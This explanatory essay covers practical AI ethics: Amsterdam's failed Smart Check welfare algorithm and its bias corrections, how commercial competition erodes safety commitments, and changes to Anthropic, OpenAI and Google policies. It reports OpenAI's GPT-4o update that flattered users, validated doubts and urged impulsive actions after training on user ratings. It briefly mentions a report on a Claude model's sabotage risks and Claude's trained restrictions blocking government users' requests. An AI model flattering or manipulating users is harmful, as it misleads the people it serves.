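Such aids may still be useful. Practitioners say that Google's *People + AI Guidebook*, a set of design guidelines, helped them notice risks to customers that they had overlooked. Nineteen of the 161 studies propose new aids for a particular product, field or stage of development, often designed with practitioners. For example, Farsight, which a team created with ten AI practitioners, helps developers identify possible harms while prototyping an application based on a language model, when a bad idea is still easy to abandon. Another team designed an impact-assessment template with developers and compliance specialists, who praised it for being practical and for matching the requirements of the EU's AI Act.

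The new aids are a promising answer to the complaint that ethics tools are too abstract, but most of the evidence is about whether people like them and can use them, rather than whether the finished products do less harm. Deng and colleagues call for more tests under real working conditions.

Performance targets that reward good documentation can also help. Two studies in the review found that such targets kept practitioners doing laborious work that earlier teams had left to volunteers. The effect presumably depends on how managers judge quality, since employees who get credit for every completed form have a reason to complete more forms.

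Some teams have also put their records to practical use by logging failures that users report in internal databases, so that colleagues can see how a system behaves in different settings. For the hiring filter, a team could record every rejection that recruiters overturned and how those applicants later performed in the job. This would give the engineers some evidence about people the filter had rejected, which the company's old hiring data could not provide.

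## Amsterdam's welfare algorithm: a careful project that failed

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a welfare algorithm, in 2019 and abandoned it in November 2023. The city recorded the project well enough for outsiders to follow it from principle to use, which few organisations do for ethical AI projects. The main account, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), is a republished MIT Technology Review article. The magazine investigated the project with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

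Amsterdam had reasons to be careful. A scandal over childcare benefits became public in 2019, the year the project began. The national government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents and, over six years, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of them of fraud. Most of the accused were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the affair in 2021. The city had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

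### What Smart Check was meant to do

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. The investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the applicant may have to wait longer for money. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

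Smart Check was supposed to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find serious errors in a larger share of those investigations. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

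The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a form of generalised additive model, so that staff could see what raised a score. It used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, which staff had labelled as "investigation-worthy" or not. An application that scored above 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 went to an investigator.

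The city also had to choose a measure of fairness, and several common ones cannot all hold at once. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the technical account of the investigation, gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the whole group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
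| Share of the whole group that it flagged wrongly (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people who did not need investigating whom it flagged (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the top three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency.

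### Consultation without the power to decide

In the autumn of 2021, city employees presented their plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives. After three meetings, the city had removed some variables, including ones that could introduce bias, such as age. The members still opposed the project. In March 2022, they wrote that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should end it. They called it "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

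The city went ahead. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved the project. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the Participation Council would ever have supported it, because there was "too much emotion in that group". That may be true, but the city could still have answered the argument about proportionality with numbers. For instance, it could have pointed out that Smart Check looked for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so the 3% understated what there was to find.

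The members could influence which variables went into the model, but not whether the city built it. Elected politicians had little more say. The city told its councillors about the project in March 2023, the month the pilot was due to start. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* later presented Smart Check as an example of participation. They praise the Participation Council's "valuable input" and note that the city discontinued the algorithm, but leave out that the council's members had asked it to do so. By then the council may no longer have existed. The city abolished it on 24 January 2024, two months after Smart Check ended, according to the city's official notice, *Besluit van de raad van de gemeente Amsterdam tot intrekking* (2024). The notice cites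 an evaluation which found that the system was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check. The city planned to consult organisations representing recipients while it prepared a replacement.

Some evidence suggests that officials could not have guessed recipients' views without asking them. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) reports surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Respondents chose between a slower decision by a human and a faster one by AI with a higher risk of wrongful rejection. Benefit recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept the AI, and non-recipients overestimated recipients' trust in it, even when paid for accurate guesses. A right of appeal to a human made little difference. These were hypothetical choices in other countries, so they show only that the Participation Council's distrust was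 not unusual.

### The first test and the correction

The city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff investigated the flagged applications again, without consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were wrong. Although the model did not use nationality or gender as inputs, by the city's chosen measure it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

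The developers also measured the caseworkers' errors, which few organisations do before they bring in an algorithm. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers used reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give the standard formula:

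weight = (share of people in the group × share of people with the label) / share of people with both

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if group and label were unrelated. Take a hypothetical set of 1,000 past investigations, half of which found a serious problem:

| Past investigations | Actual number | Number if nationality and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
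| Western, problem found | 240 | 300 | 1.25 |
| Western, no problem | 360 | 300 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 260 | 200 | 0.77 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 140 | 200 | 1.43 |

In the weighted data, half of each group has a problem, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as warning signs. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions. Afterwards, the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants were almost equal. The developers did not try to correct the bias against men.

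But reweighting does not add information or correct wrong labels. It pushes a model towards flagging equal shares of each group, which was not the goal Amsterdam had chosen, and it can move errors from one group to another. Ionescu and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which 7–14% of people had the condition the model was meant to detect. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between two groups, but when the group with more cases was a minority, about three-quarters of the improvement came from missing more of that group's cases. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a team that checked only accuracy would not have noticed. The simulation used correct labels, and a missed case is less harmful to a welfare applicant than to a patient, so the figures do not apply to Amsterdam. But errors did shift there. The model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than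 other people, and Lighthouse Reports found that this gap grew after the reweighting.

The outside evidence for the correction also has a weakness. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them and returned the totals. The city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain, though both sets led to the same conclusion.

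### The pilot

The city was confident enough to publish its claims in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness* states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it judges applications better than a member of staff. Internal tests had shown a 20% improvement in accuracy. The entry lists three impact assessments and says that an enforcement employee would check every flag, a colleague would investigate, and another would make the final decision. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, now lists the algorithm as out of use, but it still includes the claims about fairness and accuracy and omits the pilot's results.

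The pilot ran for a few months in the spring and summer of 2023, on nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, a bias the city had not checked for.

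The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because sources disagree about how applications were screened. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human was to review each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. If the technical account is right, the comparison rests on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

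### Why the correction did not hold

Nobody has established exactly why the bias reversed, but the technical account points to several weaknesses in the data.

The model learned only from people whom caseworkers had already chosen to investigate. The original model's error rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch people in that data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch. This gap could arise even if both groups made mistakes equally often. If caseworkers investigated Dutch applicants on slight suspicion but non-Dutch applicants only on strong suspicion, more of the non-Dutch investigations would find something, and the model would learn that people like them were risky. This would fit the finding that caseworkers and the original model were biased in opposite directions. The labels were also partly a matter of opinion, so some of the recorded mistakes may reflect who did the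 checking.

The live population also differed from the training data, in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating. In ordinary use, caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose that exactly half of the training cases and 7% of live applications deserved investigation, and that the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27, in the training data. In the live population those odds are multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.096, so the model would be sending people to investigators on a probability of roughly 9%. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was probably too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

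A change in population can also disturb the chosen measure of fairness, because the false positive share depends on how many people in a group have done nothing wrong. In this hypothetical example, the model treats such people exactly the same way in testing and in use:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: people with nothing wrong, per 1,000 | 500 | 400 |
| Share of them whom the model flags | 20% | 25% |
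| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| In use: people with nothing wrong, per 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 180 | 225 |

The two groups come out exactly equal in the test but not in the live system. However, if group B stands for non-Dutch applicants, this effect would have brought back the original bias against them, and Amsterdam's new bias was against Dutch nationals. Something else, perhaps the reweighting itself, must have outweighed this effect.

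Chance is another possible explanation, because 1,600 applications are not many once divided into groups. Suppose half came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 of the 800 women and 80 of the 800 men, or about 22% more women. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would appear in about one pilot in six. With twice as many wrong flags, the same relative gap would appear in only about one pilot in 25. Smaller groups are much harder to judge. If 100 migrant women and 100 migrant men each had a true rate of 5%, a gap of four or more, such as seven women and three men, would occur about a quarter of the time.

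Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model corrected for bias against migrants as a whole could still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. He added that biases against such small groups would be hard to detect. A larger pilot would have made them easier to find, but it would also have exposed more people to a model that might be unfair.

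The city knew about these risks in general. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), dated the same month as the first bias test, warns developers about prejudice in historical data, groups with too few examples, and live populations that differ from the development sample. The city had also seen how much measured bias can depend on the choice of data. In openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning*, which covers a model for finding illegal holiday rentals, the average gap in false positive rates fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when the developers mixed old and new cases before splitting the data. But knowing the risks did not give Smart Check reliable data on applicants whom nobody had investigated. The city could have collected some by investigating a random sample of applications, but that would have meant scrutinising more people it had no reason to suspect.

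### Whether the city was right to stop

De Koning said the city could not "definitely" show that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted perhaps another 12 months to refine it. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify.

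The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte's contract. The total is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. If the projected savings of €2.4 million a year were realistic, the experiment was a reasonable financial bet. IJmker and some colleagues asked whether the money would have done more good if the city had hired people to contact residents personally.

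The safeguards worked in one respect. The city decided in advance to judge the pilot on bias and performance, measured both, and stopped within months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its own welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But Amsterdam's model had passed most of the city's safeguards, including the assessments, the consultants' review and the bias test, before it failed on real applicants. The people who had objected had no power to stop it. The project ended because the model was tried on people who needed the money and a politician had to answer for the result.

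Stopping the pilot was probably right even without the evidence of bias. The model led to more investigations and was hardly better at finding problems, so it had no clear benefit to outweigh the harm. But the city could have let the developers keep working on the model. They could have raised the threshold and tested it on new applications without consequences for applicants, as they had before the pilot. This would have given the team the extra time it requested, but the Participation Council and de Zwart would still have objected, because they opposed judging welfare applicants this way however accurate the model became. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

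Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that ending it was also "a decision to go back to the analog process", in which the city had found bias against women and Dutch nationals. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. One answer is that a single model applies the same mistake to every application, while different caseworkers make different mistakes. That doesn't justify leaving the caseworkers' bias alone. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the group had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

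The city's leaders had accepted much of this argument before they stopped the pilot. In an October 2023 letter to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, they agreed that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. They promised to require the city executive's approval for high-risk algorithms and to discuss with councillors how far the city could rule out bias. The city also promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

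## How commercial and competitive pressure overrides ethical commitments

Amsterdam could stop Smart Check without losing residents to another city, but a company that delays a product may lose sales. Even a company with no competitors would feel some pressure to launch, because ethics work costs money immediately and its benefits come later, if at all. Competition adds to this pressure, since a company that holds back alone can fall behind one that doesn't.

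### Costs now, benefits later

Suppose the vendor of the hiring filter discovers the ten-point gap just before launch. Fixing it would take two months and cost $300,000 in lost sales. Launching anyway carries a 5% risk of a lawsuit that would cost $4 million three years later, an expected loss of $200,000. Launching therefore looks cheaper, but the calculation leaves out the harm to qualified women whom the filter will wrongly reject.

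The product manager may have even less reason to delay a launch for a fix. Her bonus may depend on this year's sales, and she may have changed jobs before anyone sues. A missed launch date is also easier to notice than a lawsuit that a fix prevented. These incentives probably help explain why most of the studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development, and why some companies have closed safety teams. A fix can still make commercial sense, for instance if it takes only a week or a large customer insists on it.

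### The over-flattering ChatGPT update

A company can also give good figures more weight than a concern that nobody has measured. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of what went wrong, says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

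OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

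Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who judge a model by talking to it, felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had to weigh these testers' unease against the favourable results. It launched the model and later called this the wrong decision.

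User ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, as managers' ratings are for an applicant's ability. They also suit the company commercially, because people who enjoy a conversation are more likely to come back. OpenAI's account does not mention revenue or rivals as a reason for launching, so the case does not prove that executives put profit first, but it does show how hard it is for a tester with a vague worry to stop a product that users like. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such problems, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a number.

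The company corrected the mistake within days because millions of people could see it. But a vendor could go on selling a biased hiring filter for years, because each applicant it rejects sees only their own rejection.

### Why holding back alone is costly

A simple example from game theory shows the added effect of competition. Two companies each decide whether to keep a costly safeguard. The first number in each cell of the table is the company's payoff, and the second is its rival's.

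| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Company drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a simple model, a company and its rival each choose whether to keep a safeguard, and higher numbers are better outcomes. If the rival keeps its safeguard, the company gets 4 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops its safeguard, the company gets 2 by dropping its own and 1 by keeping it. Dropping is better in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2, although both would have had 3 if they had kept their safeguards. This can happen even if neither company is careless or greedy. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

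Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 2 on any company that drops the safeguard:

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Company drops it | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

With the penalty, if the rival keeps the safeguard, the company gets 3 for keeping it and 2 for dropping it. If the rival drops it, the company gets 1 for keeping it and 0 for dropping it. The company therefore no longer needs to guess what its rival will do, and neither is penalised as long as both comply.

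Any penalty above 1 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it catches only half, a penalty of 2 has an expected value of 1, and a company gains nothing by complying. New York City's law on hiring tools had this weakness, because the city missed most of the potential breaches that state auditors later found.

Companies can sometimes cooperate without a regulator if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose two companies each keep a safeguard until the other drops it, and then drop it for good. A company that drops it first gets 4 instead of 3 in the first year, but 2 instead of 3 in every later year. If it values each year's payoff at a fraction *d* of the previous year's, the later losses add up to *d*/(1−*d*). These outweigh the first year's gain of 1 if *d* is more than one half, so a company that gives the future at least that much weight should keep the safeguard.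 But this requires each company to see whether the other has kept the safeguard, and AI laboratories keep much of their work secret.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the laboratory that develops the Claude models, made the best-known promise to hold back. In September 2023 it published the first frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers a laboratory tests for and which safeguards it will apply. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI.

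Anthropic's framework defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. If a model was going to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its development and release. The May edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

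A footnote contained an exception, which in 2023 applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic later widened it to allow the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

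Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argued that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, and that if one pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

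The payoff example explains why a company would want to drop a safeguard, but Anthropic goes further and claims that being the only company to keep one could also be worse for the public. That depends on how fast rivals would take its place. If customers moved to a less careful laboratory, a pause might achieve little, but if rivals were a year behind, it would give everyone a year to prepare. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, and the old exception would have covered much of it if it had.

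Williams and Freund report another reason for the change. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher level, because it would then have faced very costly safeguards or even a pause. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it would have liked. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Version 3.0 then removed this threshold and the duty to show that the company had dealt with the risks of crossing it. The timing does not establish that the incentive motivated the change, but the model was evidently close enough to the old threshold for the incentive to matter.

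The main changes were as follows:

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic would pause development and release | Anthropic may pause, but promises to delay only in specified situations |
| Existing protection against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Anthropic promises to maintain it whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft of a model by a hostile state | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
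| Plans for future safeguards | Required standards, some of them undefined | A public "roadmap" of specific but non-binding goals |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report every three to six months on overall risk and the reasons for continuing |

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. It will hold such a model back if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will also delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that all of those with such models have contained the risk. This resembles the strategy of keeping a safeguard as long as the rival does. However, Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions apply, so secrecy at a single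 rival could prevent the promise to match from taking effect.

Critics replied that many people had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return. They point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They argue that if the problem really is collective, the company should push harder for regulation.

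Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the update more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. This is a fair defence of the new policy, but the old promise had some value even if it was doubtful. Breaking it would have been a public event that journalists and legislators could recognise. A report in which the company calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release is unlikely to attract the same attention.

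Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. It keeps the arrangement of version 3.0, with several adjustments. In April the company had clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and had given its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. Version 3.4 guarantees the completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas previously all staff with regular security clearance were to receive them.

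Anthropic has still slowed down for safety since it dropped the pledge. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

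Competition does not rule out every unilateral delay, but Anthropic chose the length of this one and can end it at any time. Nobody outside the company could have required the delay under the current policy.

### How OpenAI and Google changed their commitments

OpenAI had already made its safeguards depend partly on its rivals. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it said it might adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

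These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to relax its safeguards quietly, but the last one is weaker than it may seem. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of dangerous requests and a rival releases a system that blocks 60%. OpenAI could lower its rate to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. A third company with a similar clause could then do the same. The only real obstacle is that OpenAI must judge that the change would add little risk, and it can reach that judgement more easily once a dangerous system is already available elsewhere.

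OpenAI's clause starts from a higher level of safeguards and allows exceptions, and Anthropic's old exception worked in much the same way. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead started from a lower level for its future safeguards, going higher if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Under either approach, the safeguards the public gets depend on how a laboratory judges its competitors.

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work for the Pentagon on analysing drone footage, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list of prohibited uses from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. In *Responsible AI* (2025), a blog post about the change, senior Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead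 it. The revised principles refer instead to human oversight and respect for international law and human rights.

The new wording returns to the vagueness of the general guidelines. An employee could point to the 2018 list and say that a weapons contract broke it. Now the same employee would have to argue that the contract violated human rights, and the company could reply that it had appropriate oversight. The executives' argument about democracies is serious, and many people who dislike weapons would rather their own country had the better ones. But Google also gained access to military customers that its old rule had excluded, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted.

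### The dispute over military use

Customers can put as much pressure on a company to drop an ethical limit as competitors can. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. The earlier dates in this table come from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

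| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, orders "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic three days to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares the use of Claude a significant supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
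| 27 August | A federal judge in California rules for Anthropic on the wider ban |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the department's exclusion of Claude |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Hegseth issued his ultimatum on the day Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy. The policy covers catastrophic risks, not terms for military customers, so the timing is no evidence that one caused the other. But within three days, the company dropped one commitment because of its rivals and kept another at the risk of losing a major customer.

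The two courts ruled on different questions. In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that she ruled it could not turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign that included orders for other agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and a ban on military contractors doing unrelated business with the company. The appeals court considered the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government technology. Only that court can review exclusions under this law.

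In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the department by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority rejected the claim that the department had punished Anthropic for its views on AI regulation, finding instead that the department acted because the company refused a contract term.

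Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The exclusion remains in force until the court rehears the case.

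The department's case has some merit. An army needs to know that its software will work in the middle of an operation, and elected politicians are accountable for military policy in a way that a software company is not. But "any lawful use" rules out only what the law already prohibits, and legislation has often lagged behind the technology. The department also went beyond an ordinary disagreement between buyer and seller when it declared the company a security risk instead of merely buying from someone else. In terms of the payoff example, this added a penalty for keeping the safeguard, which makes dropping it even more attractive to the next supplier.

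Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity. This suggests they saw a common interest in being able to refuse, even though their employers stood to gain the business.

### Whether ethics costs money

IEEE's 2016 draft predicted that ethical design would give companies a competitive edge. If it did, most of these conflicts would disappear. The survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey offers some support, because more respondents said their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents than said the policies had no significant effect. But a well-run company may have both a policy and fewer incidents without one causing the other. Nearly half the respondents also named limited resources as an obstacle, which would be odd if the work clearly paid for itself.

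Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022) surveyed AI start-ups for *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups* and found that 58% had a set of ethical principles. Some had made sacrifices to follow them, such as discarding training data or turning down business. Start-ups that shared data with large technology companies, or had experience of complying with the GDPR, were more likely to have made such sacrifices.

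Losing data or a customer can be serious for a small company, so the survey is stronger evidence that some firms mean what they say than a published principle is. It also suggests that outside demands help firms keep their commitments. A start-up whose partner or regulator already expects careful handling of data loses less by being careful, and may lose the partner if it isn't. But the survey relied on the companies' own accounts and could not show whether the start-ups that made sacrifices did worse in the long run.

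Amodei believes that ethical commitments can help companies recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". In the payoff example, keeping the safeguard would be the better choice even without a regulator if the resulting reputation were worth more than 1 to the company.

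In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, doubts that this is enough. He suspects that some candidates name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of the practice's importance. He also objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to build more powerful AI as well as one towards better safeguards. He argues that running both races is not worth it if Anthropic's standards are still inadequate.

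Refusing the Pentagon did not ruin Anthropic, which began trading on the stock market in November 2026. But Anthropic is one of the most successful companies in its industry, and a smaller supplier might not have survived the loss of a major customer. Some commitments also do more commercial harm than others. The makers of the biased health-care software could reduce the bias by changing what it predicted, whereas a laboratory that keeps a promise to pause may lose its lead. Companies are likely to keep the commitments that do them little harm, and evidence that those are profitable is a poor guide to the more damaging ones.

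### Calls for binding rules

In 2026 many people in the AI industry asked for rules that would bind everyone in it. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means for a future slowdown rather than an immediate slowdown. This fits the payoff example, because people who expect to want a joint slowdown later need a way to check that everyone is complying, and building one takes time.

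In September, Amodei went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, Amodei outlined a proposed law that would require risk assessment, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also let the government hold back dangerous training, and make a laboratory wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

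Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day version of the waiting period. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 is roughly what the payoff example implies, since a company can accept a longer delay if its rivals have to accept it too. Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build the technology first.

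Critics call such proposals regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the term for the November plan. The suspicion is reasonable because large companies can spread the cost of audits and lawyers over far more revenue than small ones can. Anthropic already has outside evaluators on its premises, so a law requiring them would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that has none.

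Other parts of the plan are harder to explain as self-interest. A waiting period for the most advanced models would fall mainly on the few companies that build them, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants individual states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness, even when they have followed the rules. An industry trying to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite on both points.

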